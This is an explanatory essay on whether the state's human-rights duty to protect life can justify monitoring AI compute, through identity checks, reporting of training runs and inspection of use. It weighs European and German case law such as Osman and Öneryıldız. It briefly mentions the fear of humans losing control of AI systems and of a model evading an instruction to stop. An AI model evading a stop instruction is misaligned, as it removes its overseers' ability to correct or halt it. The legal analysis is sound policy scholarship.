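# The state's duty to protect life and the proportionality of monitoring AI development

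## What the duty to protect life is and how courts weigh it

The duty to protect life is a rule of human rights law that requires a state to act against dangers to people's lives, including dangers that other people create. Courts have applied it to domestic violence, industrial accidents, road safety and, recently, climate change. It adds to the older and better-known rule that the state must not kill.

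The duty is relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers and officials fear an AI catastrophe, meaning mass loss of life caused by the misuse of an AI system or by humans losing control of one. If the duty covers this risk, it might oblige governments to act. It might also help a government defend a rule it has already made, such as one requiring companies to check who rents their computing power, when people whose rights the rule limits challenge it in court.

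Most of the case law comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life, which no state may suspend in peacetime. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may limit these rights only on grounds the article lists and only as far as necessary.

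### Duties to refrain and duties to act

A negative obligation requires a state to refrain from something, such as killing people arbitrarily or reading their letters without good reason, while a positive obligation requires it to act to secure a right. In most cases on positive obligations, according to Stoyanova's *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), no act of the state was the immediate cause of the harm, but the victim argues that the authorities should have prevented it, perhaps by warning of a hazard or controlling a third party.

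The limits of such a duty are hard to define. Modern states regulate so much that there is nearly always some step officials could have taken to make the harm less likely. Stoyanova also notes the paradox that the more a state does to protect people, the more exposed it becomes to the complaint that it did too little. In 1988 the Strasbourg court declined to develop a general theory of positive obligations, and it has worked case by case since. In Stoyanova's reconstruction, the limits depend on what the authorities knew or should have known, how closely their failure is connected with the harm, and what could reasonably be expected of them.

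The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the case law that does not bind the judges, divides the positive obligation under Article 2 into two duties. The framework duty requires the state to have laws, supervision and enforcement that protect life in general. It applies to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake, and the Court has found positive obligations in settings as different as hospitals, trains, building sites and deep-sea diving. The operational duty requires the authorities to take practical steps against a particular threat that they know of or should know of. Since *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), this duty has applied only where there is a real and immediate risk to life.

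Applied to AI, the framework duty would concern the rules for a whole industry, such as licensing, reporting and inspection. The operational duty would concern something like a tip-off that a named group is using a model to design a pathogen. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that Article 2 does not guarantee everyone absolute security, and that the operational duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The operational duty is also one of means, so a state that took appropriate steps has not breached it merely because those steps failed. The judges try to assess the case on what officials knew at the time.

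Article 8 also creates positive obligations, so the state may have to protect people's privacy from private parties, not only from the state itself. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article gives the example of a state that had to protect an employee's private life from a private employer's conduct. If a law makes a cloud company collect information about its customers, the state may also have to ensure that the company does not abuse that information.

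German constitutional law has a close counterpart, the duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*). The Federal Constitutional Court derived it in 1975 from the right to life in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, read together with the guarantee of human dignity. In 1993 the court added the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*), which means protective measures must not fall below a constitutional minimum. On the privacy side, German law has since 1983 recognised people's right to decide how their personal data is used.

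The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects life (Article 2), private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8). Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, it has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. An EU monitoring rule would therefore have to comply with the Charter.

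### Two ways the duty reaches a court

In a complaint of inaction, a person says the state did too little to protect them. *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland*, which the Strasbourg court decided in 2020, is an example. A student with serious mental health problems had killed people at his school with a gun he had a licence for. Relatives of the dead argued, among other things, that the police should have obtained his medical and military records before judging him fit to own it.

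The Court did not accept that part of the argument. As Stoyanova recounts, the judges treated the confidentiality of health data as a vital principle under Article 8 and said that police access to it cannot be routine. They added that nobody could tell whether the records would have changed the assessment of the risk. Finland still lost, because the police had not taken the student's gun away as a precaution after he posted material online that contained no specific threat but cast doubt on his fitness to have a firearm. The Court observed that seizing the gun would not have interfered significantly with anyone's competing rights.

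The case matters beyond firearms because it suggests that life does not always prevail over privacy, even if life is the weightier interest. One right can create many obligations of different strength, and Stoyanova argues that a court has to compare the specific measure the duty would require with the specific intrusion it would cause. In *Kotilainen*, the duty covered the easy, narrow step but not routine access to medical files. Even that limited duty drew a partial dissent from Judge Eicke, who warned of regulatory overreach in the name of ever greater security.

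When someone complains that a state measure limits their rights, the state can also defend the measure by citing its duty to protect life. The person before the court is then the one burdened by the measure, while the people it protects are absent and perhaps unidentifiable.

The burden of justification also differs. A state that interferes with a right carries a heavy burden, because limits on rights must be interpreted narrowly. The Court has never placed a general burden on states to justify their omissions, and Stoyanova doubts that it could, since states are always leaving something undone. The standards can also differ within a single article. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), which concerned the death of an officer during a police operation, the Court explained that the positive obligation to protect him required reasonable measures. The negative obligation towards the armed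 man the police were confronting was stricter and allowed no more force than was absolutely necessary.

In the monitoring of AI development, the duty to protect life matters mainly as a defence of measures the state has taken. No AI catastrophe has happened, so anyone complaining of inaction would have to show that a future danger already engaged the state's duty towards them. A parliament can pass a monitoring law for its own reasons, without any such complaint, and the likely challengers are cloud companies, AI developers and their customers. The government would then want to know how much weight a court would give its duty to protect life.

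The state would not have to prove that it was obliged to pass the law, because a state may be permitted to act without being obliged to. In German doctrine, the legislature may choose any measure between a floor, set by the prohibition of insufficient protection, and a ceiling, set by the prohibition of excessive interference. A reporting rule for AI developers could fall between the two, in which case a court would uphold the rule if parliament passed it but would not order parliament to pass it. Even if the state has some duty to act against AI catastrophe, that duty does not necessarily require any particular form of monitoring.

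### The stages of proportionality review

Courts test a state's measure for proportionality by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, is suitable for reaching that aim, is necessary, and strikes a fair balance. The measure must first have a basis in law. German and EU courts tend to take these questions one by one. The Strasbourg court usually merges suitability, necessity and balance into one question, whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", but it considers the same things.

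An everyday example is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic*. Czech law required parents to have their children vaccinated against nine well-known diseases. The authorities could fine parents who refused without good reason, and preschools could turn their children away. Families complained under Article 8. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, found by sixteen votes to one that there was no violation, according to the Court's press release, *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021).

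*Legitimate aim.* Article 8 lists the purposes for which a state may limit private life. They include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, and the protection of health and other people's rights. Compulsory vaccination serves both health and the rights of children who cannot be vaccinated. Few measures fail at this stage, and a rule meant to prevent mass deaths from AI would probably pass easily.

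To be *suitable*, a measure must be capable of advancing its aim. A vaccination duty would fail this test if the vaccines did not work. According to Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the Court's case law, the judges relied on the scientific consensus that vaccines are safe and effective. This part of the example carries over least well to AI, where experts disagree about how large the danger is and which precautions would reduce it.

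A measure is *necessary* if no milder one would work as well. The Czech state could have relied on information campaigns and left vaccination to parents' choice, as some other European countries do. Under the Strasbourg version of the test, the state must show a pressing social need, and the Court found that protecting individual and public health and guarding against a fall in vaccination rates met this requirement. It did not require the Czech Republic to adopt the mildest policy in Europe.

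*Fair balance.* A measure can pass every earlier test and still restrict rights too much for what it achieves. The Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finds that a statutory vaccination duty did not breach the European Convention* identifies the deciding factors: the authorities could not vaccinate anyone by force, the penalties were minor, and a high rate of vaccination in society was important. If Czech officials had been allowed to vaccinate children by force, the court might have found a breach despite the same aim and scientific evidence.

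Strasbourg Observers reports that in *Vavřička* the Court relied on states' positive obligations to protect life and health when it assessed necessity and proportionality. The case is therefore direct authority that the duty to protect life can count in favour of a measure. It leaves open how much difference the duty made, since the Czech government could have cited public health without mentioning any obligation.

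Whether the label matters depends partly on Stoyanova's distinction between a right that conflicts with the general interest and one that conflicts with another person's right. A right normally has special force against the general interest, because rights exist to limit what society may demand of one person for everyone else's benefit. When the state can show that another person's right is also at stake, both rights have that force and they have equal standing. She concedes that the line is hard to draw, since phrases like "public safety" often conceal the rights of actual people. It is even harder to draw when the state is protecting an entire population and nobody can say who would have died.

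*Kurt v. Austria* (2021) also links danger to proportionality. A mother complained that the authorities should have detained her husband before he killed their son. The Court answered that detention, however good its purpose, would have had to meet the strict conditions of Article 5, which protects liberty. But it said that the nature and severity of the assessed risk are always an important factor in deciding whether a protective measure is proportionate. A government defending rules against AI catastrophe would surely cite that statement, since few risks are more severe, while its opponents would stress that the Court was referring to a risk that had been assessed.

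### The margin of appreciation

How strictly the European Court of Human Rights applies these tests depends on the margin of appreciation, the room for choice that it leaves to states. It leaves this room because it is an international body that reviews the decisions of 46 countries and is often less well placed than a national parliament to make policy. According to the Court's guide to Article 8, the margin is narrower when a particularly important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. It is wider when European states do not agree on how important the interest is or how best to protect it, and often wider when a state has to balance competing private and public interests or competing Convention rights. The Court also gives special weight to national policy-makers on general questions about which people in a democracy can reasonably differ.

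In *Vavřička* the Court allowed a wide margin of appreciation, partly because European states had not agreed on a single way to reach high vaccination rates. The case also shows that the law can permit a measure without requiring it. The Court accepted the Czech Republic's compulsory vaccination without condemning countries that keep vaccination voluntary, although it held that all states have a duty to protect health.

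For AI, the factors seem to conflict. The Court tends to defer to states on new technology policy where they have little agreement. It is less likely to defer once a measure reaches the content of private communications. Even a state with a wide margin must justify an interference, and Judge Wojtyczek, the only dissenter in *Vavřička*, insisted that this burden falls on the state.

### Three measures as a running example

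"Monitoring AI development" could mean anything from requiring a registration form to reading a customer's files, and the law may well treat the extremes differently. The discussion below therefore uses three specific measures. All are forms of compute monitoring, which means rules that let a state or a provider see who uses large amounts of AI computing power, and for what. Computing power is useful to monitor because training the most capable AI systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies.

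**Measure (a)**, identity checks, requires a company that rents out large amounts of computing power to verify who its customers are, much as a bank does before it opens an account. The check covers names, addresses and, for a firm, the people who own or control it, but not what the customer does with the machines. The measure affects customers' private life and personal data, and it ends anonymous rental above a certain size. It also burdens the cloud company, which can invoke the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the EU Charter.

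**Measure (b), compulsory reporting,** requires a developer to tell a public authority about any training run above a size threshold. A training run is the long computation in which a developer produces a model from data. The EU's AI Act sets a partial precedent by requiring notification for the largest general-purpose models. Compulsory reporting mostly affects companies, which mainly risk losing control over business secrets. A report on the size and date of a run needs to contain almost no personal data. The effect on rights grows if the authority also demands details of the training data or publishes what it receives.

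Under **measure (c), inspection of use**, the cloud company or a public authority looks at what customers run, which may include their code, their data and the models they are building. This affects the confidentiality of customers' work and communications, and for a journalist or a researcher it may also affect freedom of expression. Inspection can also expose information about people other than the customers, such as patient records held by a hospital or client letters held by a law firm, and those people may not learn that somebody has looked.

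Measure (c) is clearly the most serious for privacy, but (b) may intrude on an individual less than (a) does, because (b) concerns a computation and (a) concerns a person. The duty to protect life may support one of these measures and provide little or no support for another.

### Four views of how far the duty reaches

No court appears to have decided whether the duty to protect life requires action against AI catastrophe, or whether it counts in favour of a measure like (a), (b) or (c). There is also little academic work on the subject. In *Agora*, an introduction to a set of essays on AI and the right to life, Sancin (2024) found no in-depth research on the relationship between the two. The essays deal with autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, space activities and supply chains. Anyone who applies the duty to monitoring AI development is therefore arguing by analogy from cases about other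 dangers.

People who argue from the duty to protect life can reach four different positions. The narrowest builds on *Osman* and holds that only near and specific threats trigger the duty, so a general fear about future AI systems does not. A broader view starts from *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a 2004 judgment on a deadly explosion at a rubbish tip, and holds that states must regulate dangerous technology before it does harm. A third draws on climate litigation, chiefly the German Constitutional Court's *Neubauer* order of 2021 and the Strasbourg court's *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment of 2024, and holds that if a state does nothing today, people's freedom will have to be restricted more later. The fourth comes from surveillance case law. Its supporters may accept the duty to protect life, but they deny that it can widen the state's powers to watch people.

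## The view that only near and specific threats trigger the duty

Supporters of the narrowest view object to letting courts decide what the state must do about dangers that are neither near nor specific. They can hold this view without thinking that fears about future AI systems are foolish.

If the duty had no threshold, anyone could ask a court to order precautions against whatever disaster they feared, whether a pandemic, a solar storm that brings down the power grid or an AI system that escapes human control. Each request might sound reasonable, but judges would hear them one at a time, on evidence that the parties had chosen, and would not see what else the state could do with the same money and staff. The people who sued first would therefore influence how the security budget was set.

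Fears can also conflict. One person may say that the state endangers lives by letting companies build ever more capable AI, and another that it endangers lives by slowing research that could cure diseases. A duty that covered every conceivable danger would support both claims, so it would give officials no guidance.

Another argument for the threshold is that it protects freedom. Almost every precaution restricts somebody, so an unlimited duty to prevent harm would always give governments a reason to impose restrictions. A threshold limits the duty to dangers clear enough for a court to say, without hindsight, that the authorities should have acted.

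### *Osman v. the United Kingdom*

The usual authority for the threshold is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned a London schoolboy and a teacher who had become obsessed with him.

In 1986 the headmaster of Homerton House School noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had developed an attachment to a pupil called Ahmet Osman. By March 1987 Paget-Lewis had given Ahmet money and presents, photographed him, and followed another boy home because he was jealous of that boy's friendship with Ahmet. Sexual graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and someone stole their files from the school office. In April Paget-Lewis changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. The headmaster met the police five times between early March and early May, and the Court later accepted that he had told them about all of this.

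Somebody then began attacking the family's property, throwing a brick through a window, bursting the tyres of the father's car, smashing its windscreen and jamming the house's front door lock with glue. The local education authority suspended Paget-Lewis in June but let him teach at other schools from August. Its psychiatrist had examined him three times and had not found him mentally ill, but advised that he should leave Homerton House.

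In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van in which the other boy was travelling. The van's driver said that Paget-Lewis had remarked that in a few months he would be "doing life". A week later he told education officials that he blamed the deputy head for the loss of his job, and he mentioned Hungerford, the scene of a massacre earlier that year. The officials left a message for the police, who went to his home to arrest him on suspicion of criminal damage, but he was not there. The police did not know that he was teaching at another school that day, and they did little more to find him than list him as wanted on the national police computer.

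Paget-Lewis stole a shotgun in January 1988. On 7 March he shot dead Ahmet's father, Ali Osman, and seriously wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the home of the deputy head, wounded him and killed his son. When the police arrested him the next morning, he asked why they had not stopped him after all the warning signs he had given.

Ali Osman's widow and Ahmet sued the police for negligence, but the Court of Appeal in London dismissed the claim, holding that public policy barred negligence suits against the police over the investigation of crime. They then complained to Strasbourg that the United Kingdom had failed to protect life under Article 2.

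The British government accepted that Article 2 could sometimes require the police to protect one person from another. It argued for a strict test, under which the authorities must have taken responsibility for the person's safety and their failure must amount to gross dereliction or wilful disregard of duty. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the requirement of gross negligence or wilful disregard as too rigid, because states must protect rights in a practical and effective way. It instead adopted a test with four elements.

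The authorities must have *known, or ought to have known*, of the risk at the time. "Ought to" means that officials cannot escape the duty by being careless, and "at the time" means that they are not judged with hindsight. A ministry that left a warning from its own AI testers unread could not plead ignorance, but it would not be at fault for missing a danger that became obvious only afterwards.

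The risk to life must have been *real and immediate*. The judgment does not define these words, and much of the later argument has been about what "immediate" means.

The risk must have threatened *an identified individual or individuals*. On its face this excludes dangers to the public in general.

Finally, the authorities must have *failed to take measures within their powers* that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk. This part of the test is fairly generous to victims, because they need not prove that the measure would have saved a life. It also does not require the police to do anything the law forbids.

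In the same judgment, the Court said that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, because policing modern societies is difficult, people behave unpredictably, and the authorities have to choose how to use their resources. The Court added that the police must respect other people's rights while they prevent crime, a point that now matters a great deal in arguments about surveillance.

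The Osmans lost their Article 2 claim by seventeen votes to three. The majority found no decisive stage at which the police knew or should have known that the family's lives were in real and immediate danger. In the spring of 1987 the police could reasonably leave the matter to the school, because nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was at risk. It would have been unreasonable to expect them to judge Paget-Lewis highly dangerous when a psychiatrist had not. The vandalism was not life-threatening, and no evidence tied it to Paget-Lewis, although the detective on the case wrote that nobody doubted he was responsible. The threats were cryptic and seemed to be aimed at other people.

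The family also listed steps that the police could have taken, such as searching the teacher's home or having him detained under mental health law. The majority answered that no one could say these steps *would in fact* have removed the danger. That is harder to prove than what the Court's newly announced test required, which was only that the steps *might* have been expected to work. The judges also refused to criticise the police for giving weight to the presumption of innocence.

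The family won part of its case. The Court found that the English courts had breached the right to a fair hearing by refusing to examine the negligence claim, and it awarded the widow and her son £10,000 each. Because of the judgment, British police who have intelligence of a threat to someone's life now warn that person, in notices known as Osman warnings.

The Osmans lost on Article 2 even though they could point to a named suspect, a known target and a year of reports to the police. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the duty to AI. A complainant who feared an AI catastrophe would have to rely on a danger to everyone from systems whose makers, users and behaviour nobody can yet specify.

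### How the Strasbourg court has loosened the test

The requirement of an identified victim was the first to be dropped. *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), a European Court of Human Rights case, arose from a bank robbery near Milan in November 1989. The robbers fled on foot, tried to seize a passing car and shot the young man driving it. The gunman was serving more than fifteen years for attempted murder, armed robbery and other offences, and had not returned from two days' leave granted by a judge. One accomplice was on day release, and another had failed to return to the same prison from leave a few weeks earlier.

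The victim died because he happened to drive past, so nobody could have named him in advance. The Court nevertheless extended *Osman* by examining whether Italy had breached a duty to give society general protection against violent prisoners, and by treating the relevant danger as one to the public at large.

Italy still won, because its judges had relied on favourable reports from prison staff and had no indication that releasing these men would create a real and immediate threat to life. The government's figures for 1991 to 2001 also showed that no more than 1.12% of prisoners on leave had absconded. A government that adopts a policy of prison leave knows that it will sooner or later release somebody who kills. *Mastromatteo* therefore suggests that a state may accept a small statistical risk to the whole population to pursue another legitimate purpose, provided that it screens individual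 cases with reasonable care.

The duty can cover people whom nobody can name, which removes one objection to applying it to an AI catastrophe. But a government could compare its AI policy to Italy's prison leave policy and say that it too had accepted a low risk in return for social benefits. The comparison is imperfect, because Italy could estimate the risk from its record of past leave, and a single failure there could not kill thousands of people.

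*Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned an attack closer in scale to a catastrophe. In September 2004 armed militants took more than a thousand people hostage at a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than three hundred people died. The Court found that the authorities had held sufficiently specific information for some days beforehand about a planned attack in the area, linked to an educational institution and the start of the school year. They did too little to stop the attackers from gathering and travelling, and they neither strengthened security at the school nor warned its staff. The Court held that Russia had breached the duty to protect life, even though the authorities could not tell from the information which children were in danger.

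*Tagayeva* is the best Strasbourg authority for applying the operational duty to the misuse of AI. If the authorities received a tip-off that a particular group would release an AI-designed pathogen within weeks, the number and anonymity of the potential victims would not excuse inaction. The case gives much less support to an argument based on a general forecast. The Russian authorities knew roughly who was planning the attack, where, when and against what kind of target. A warning that some developer may one day build a model that somebody could misuse includes none of these details.

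The Court reconsidered the word "immediate" in *Kurt v. Austria*, where a father had shot and killed his son at school. The mother had reported her husband for violence and threats, and the police had barred him from the family home a few days before the killing. The Grand Chamber said that domestic violence differs from a single incident like the one in *Osman*. It tends to recur in cycles and get worse, so officials who know that a man has been violent must take into account the likelihood that he will be violent again, even if no attack seems to be minutes or hours away. They must also assess the danger on their own initiative and not rely only on what the victim tells them. The judges still found no breach, by ten votes to seven, because the information the police had did not show a real and immediate risk to the boy's life.

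In *Kurt*, the Court could relax the requirement that a threat be "immediate" because police and researchers have seen the same pattern of escalation in a great many families. Someone might extend this reasoning to AI by arguing that "immediate" should fit the kind of danger in question. If a harm develops over months and then becomes unstoppable, waiting until it is hours away defeats the purpose of the duty. That is a fair argument about timing, but there is no comparable history of AI catastrophes to show that one stage usually leads to the next.

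All three cases still involved particular people the authorities already had some reason to consider dangerous. The Court has become more flexible about who the victims are and how soon the harm will come, but it has not turned the operational duty into a duty to prepare for every serious possibility. Even in its 2024 climate judgment, *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it looked for some closeness in time between the threat and the present before it would apply Article 2.

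### Remote technological risks in German law

German constitutional law puts less weight on immediacy because its leading cases concern technologies that may cause harm years after the state permits them. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the law that allowed the authorities to license the Kalkar fast breeder, a nuclear reactor that can produce more fuel than it uses. The court had to decide how much danger a legislature may allow when nobody can rule out an accident.

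The court answered that such an accident must be practically impossible given the state of science and technology. Everyone must bear the residual risk as part of living in a technological society. The court restated the idea in a later order, BVerfG (2010). Residual risk in this sense begins where reasonable doubt ends. It is the possibility that present knowledge is wrong in a way no one can usefully test or argue about, so a danger does not count as residual risk merely because it is improbable.

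The 2010 order concerned the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, which was preparing to run it at energies no laboratory had reached before. Under one theory of gravity, the collisions might create tiny black holes. A German woman who lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, believed that one of them could grow and swallow the Earth, perhaps in less than five years. She wanted the courts to make Germany, one of CERN's twenty member states, press for a limit on the energy of the collisions until someone had disproved the danger by experiment.

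Most physicists saw no danger, for several separate reasons. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. Even if it did not, the collider would only reproduce what cosmic rays have always done when they strike the atmosphere, without harming the Earth. Very dense stars also exist, which would be impossible if tiny black holes could destroy them.

A chamber of the court refused to take up the complaint. It reasoned that the woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about," as translated in the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

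In the order, the BVerfG said that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act, so it did not dismiss disasters merely because they are unlikely. Where many people could suffer serious harm, an early recognised tendency towards that harm is in principle enough to trigger the duty. If experts discuss a catastrophe as a possibility, or at least cannot entirely rule it out, and the account of how it would happen is comprehensible, public authorities must take suitable precautions. Authorities that are taking part in the dangerous activity must stop doing so.

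This sliding scale is hard to reconcile with the narrowest view because it does not require the harm to be near, and it lowers the threshold for the kind of event that people fear from AI. But before the scale applies, a complainant must show that some danger exists, and the size of the feared harm does not help to show that.

If a large enough harm could make up for missing evidence, a complainant with a weak case would only need to predict something worse. A claim that an experiment will end the world would always outweigh a well-documented claim that a factory will poison a village. The chamber said that authorities would then be unable to tell the warnings they must investigate from mere prophecies, and anyone could stop a research project by inventing a disaster.

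The court therefore required a minimum of explanation from the complainant. She must describe a connection between the activity and the harm that other people can examine independently, and she must address the arguments against it. Isolated warnings are not enough, and neither is challenging the state to prove her wrong. The woman in the collider case had relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or even outlined.

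The chamber also declined to decide which physicists were right. The government has to draw on the available knowledge, consider every defensible scientific view and carry out a risk analysis, but it need not follow every view. Once the government has done this responsibly, a court has no standard for substituting its own judgment. This principle gives supporters of the narrow view much of what they want, since it keeps judges from deciding security policy without requiring the danger to be immediate.

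### A duty without an admissible complaint

In *IT security vulnerabilities* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a duty to protect but still turned away the complainants who invoked it. A police law in the state of Baden-Württemberg allowed officers to place surveillance software on suspects' devices. They could do this by exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the maker of the hardware or software does not yet know about. The complainants argued that this gave the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, leaving everyone else open to attack by criminals.

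The court agreed that the state had a duty. Ordinarily the state has only a general mandate to help protect people's computers from attack. This becomes a specific duty when security flaws could cause major damage, the people affected cannot protect themselves, and a public authority knows about the flaws. The court derived the duty from the secrecy of telecommunications and the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. The decision therefore did not concern the right to life, but it cited a right-to-life case to support the step from a general to a specific duty.

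The duty required a legal framework for authorities that discover a flaw. Under it, an authority must weigh the risk of keeping the flaw open against the benefit for surveillance, and report the flaw to the developer unless the benefit is greater. The duty did not require the police to report every flaw or give up surveillance.

The complaint was nevertheless inadmissible because the complainants had not explained why the existing law as a whole was inadequate. They had said too little about safeguards in the police law, data protection rules, a new cybersecurity statute and an official procedure for reporting incidents. They also should have gone to the administrative courts first, so that those courts could establish what the existing rules required.

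These procedural points rest on a very limited standard of review. The court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

Under the order, the complainants did not have to show that they were in greater danger than other people. It was enough that they used computer systems that might contain unknown flaws, as a large part of the population presumably did. A danger shared by everyone may thus still affect each person enough to let them complain.

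The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil rights group behind the complaint, calls the decision a win despite its outcome because of what the court said about the duty. It also says Germany has not yet put the required protections in place. A court's statement that a duty exists can therefore help in political argument even if the people the duty is meant to protect are no safer for years.

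### What the narrow view leaves open for AI

Most of these obstacles matter only when someone complains of inaction. The *Osman* threshold determines when a failure to take practical steps becomes a breach, not when a parliament may pass a law. The rules that require a complaint to be explained and taken to other courts first apply to the person who demands protection. A cloud company that challenged mandatory identity checks could not defeat them by showing that no citizen could have sued to have them introduced.

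The rule against imposing an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities also has little force in such a case, because they have accepted the burden voluntarily. Customers can still object that the measure burdens them too heavily, but that is the ordinary question of proportionality.

Judicial restraint may also help a government that chooses to regulate. In the collider case, it helped the German government defend its decision not to intervene. If the same government assessed AI risk responsibly and decided to require reports of large training runs, it could cite the same passage and ask judges not to substitute their own view of the science. Judges would probably examine such a law more closely than an omission, because it would restrict people's rights. The court in the collider case also warned against demanding so much proof of safety that research suffers.

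In both kinds of case, the government still needs a coherent account of the danger. To defend a monitoring rule, it would have to explain how an AI system could cause mass deaths and at what point the rule might prevent them. Without that explanation, a court could not tell whether the rule was suitable, even if the government cited a large number of possible victims.

The narrow view can also weaken a government's case. If the threshold is not met, ministers can say that they chose to protect the public, but not that Article 2 required this step. They may then have to rely on public safety as a general interest, and lose the advantage that Stoyanova describes when one person's right conflicts with another's. Under this view, a credible tip-off about one customer could require the authorities to look at what that customer is running, if they have lawful powers to do so, but it would give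 them no reason to check everyone else's identity.

It is less clear whether AI risk could pass the test in the collider case. As with the collider, nobody has observed the catastrophe, part of the argument is theoretical, and experts disagree. A complainant who simply demanded that the government prove AI safe would fail for the same reason the woman did.

But CERN and the German government denied that the collider was dangerous, and even the physicists who disagreed claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. With AI, several leading developers and some public bodies themselves say that catastrophic misuse or loss of control is possible, so a court could hardly call these warnings isolated. Nobody could test parts of the complainant's black hole scenario, but researchers can test for some of the steps that could lead to an AI disaster, such as whether a model gives useful help with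 a dangerous experiment or evades an instruction to stop.

Such statements are not proof, because a company may exaggerate the power of its products to impress investors or to encourage rules that hurt its rivals, and its warnings may be as vague as anyone else's. The BVerfG distinguished the nuclear cases from the collider case because everyone agreed that deadly radioactivity existed and argued only about whether engineers could control it. AI seems to fall between the reactor and the collider. Misuse is closer to the reactor, since dangerous pathogens and people who would use them already exist, and the dispute is mainly about how much a model adds to the danger. Loss of control requires more assumptions about what future systems will do and whether people could still stop them.

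A carefully argued complaint about AI would probably satisfy the requirement of coherence, at least if it concerned misuse. The complainants would then have to meet the requirements of the 2021 order, which is much harder than showing that a catastrophe is possible. They would have to go through the EU's AI Act, the criminal law and the rules on dangerous pathogens, and explain why all of these together were completely inadequate or fell significantly short.

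Their best argument might rest on what a public authority knows. If a state institute tested an unreleased model and found a dangerous capability that the public could not guard against, its position would resemble that of police officers who know of a secret software flaw. The resemblance would be weaker if the model's developer already knew of the capability, because the court based the special duty partly on the software developers' ignorance of the flaw. And the duty might require only a proper procedure for deciding what to do with the information.

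*Osman* is also weak support for the view that the state has no duty until a threat is near and specific. Its threshold of a real and immediate risk applied to practical police measures against a particular danger. The judgment separately describes a primary duty to have effective criminal law and the machinery to enforce it, and does not limit that duty to cases where someone faces such a risk.

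## The view that states must regulate dangerous technology before harm occurs

The broader view starts from the primary duty that the European Court of Human Rights described in *Osman*. If a state must have laws and enforcement that protect life in general, it needs them before anyone dies, especially for activities that can kill many people at once. On this view, officials must regulate an activity once they know it is dangerous, even if they do not know who is at risk or when harm might occur.

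Ordinary safety law already regulates before harm occurs. Governments require inspections of every boiler because nobody can tell without inspecting them which one will burst, and inspectors can find the faulty one only if the law gives them access. Supporters of the broader view would argue that the same applies to AI, because by the time a threat is specific enough for the police to act on, it may be too late to create the powers and hire the staff needed to stop it.

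### The explosion at Ümraniye

Supporters of this view rely mainly on *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a judgment by the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights about a rubbish tip in Istanbul.

The city began tipping household waste on a hillside in the district of Ümraniye in the early 1970s, when the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. Over the years people built homes around the tip without permission, some only fifty metres from the refuse. Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve relatives. The authorities left him alone, charged residents council tax and supplied them with public services.

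In 1991 Ümraniye District Council, which was preparing to sue the city over the rubbish tip, asked a court to appoint experts. The experts reported on 7 May that the site had no fence, no drainage and no system for collecting gas. Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air in a certain proportion, and the experts found nothing on the site to prevent this. They warned that the damage "could be very substantial".

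Within six weeks the report had reached the councils, the governor of Istanbul and the Prime Minister's Environment Office, which urged the local authorities to fix the problems. The city and two other districts asked a court to set the report aside, then let the case lapse. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye applied to have the tip temporarily closed. The city council opposed the application and was planning modern replacement sites, due for completion in 1993.

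The methane exploded on 28 April 1993. A landslide of refuse buried about ten homes, and thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. A criminal court later convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and gave them suspended fines worth less than ten euros.

In Strasbourg, the Turkish government argued that the danger had not been immediate, that states have to solve such problems through general policy, and that Öneryıldız had knowingly settled illegally beside a rubbish tip. It also warned against reading Article 2 so broadly that merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station might count as a violation.

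The European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Turkey had failed to protect the victims' lives. It said the framework duty applies with particular force to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. A state must have rules that suit the special features of each such activity, particularly the level of risk to life. The rules must govern the activity's licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people it endangers. The Court particularly emphasised the public's right to information. It also required procedures for identifying technical shortcomings and errors by the people in charge.

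Campaigners for AI regulation could take much of their programme from that list, but Turkey lost despite having rules. Its solid-waste regulations already required a drainage system that would release the gas safely. The Court objected that the authorities had let the site open and run in breach of technical standards, and that there was no coherent system of supervision to make those responsible act or the various authorities cooperate. It thought the city could have installed gas extraction in time without excessive cost. The government could not show that anyone had told the residents about the danger, and the Court thought a warning alone would not have been enough. A government that passed an AI statute and then neglected to enforce it could therefore still be in breach of its duty to protect life.

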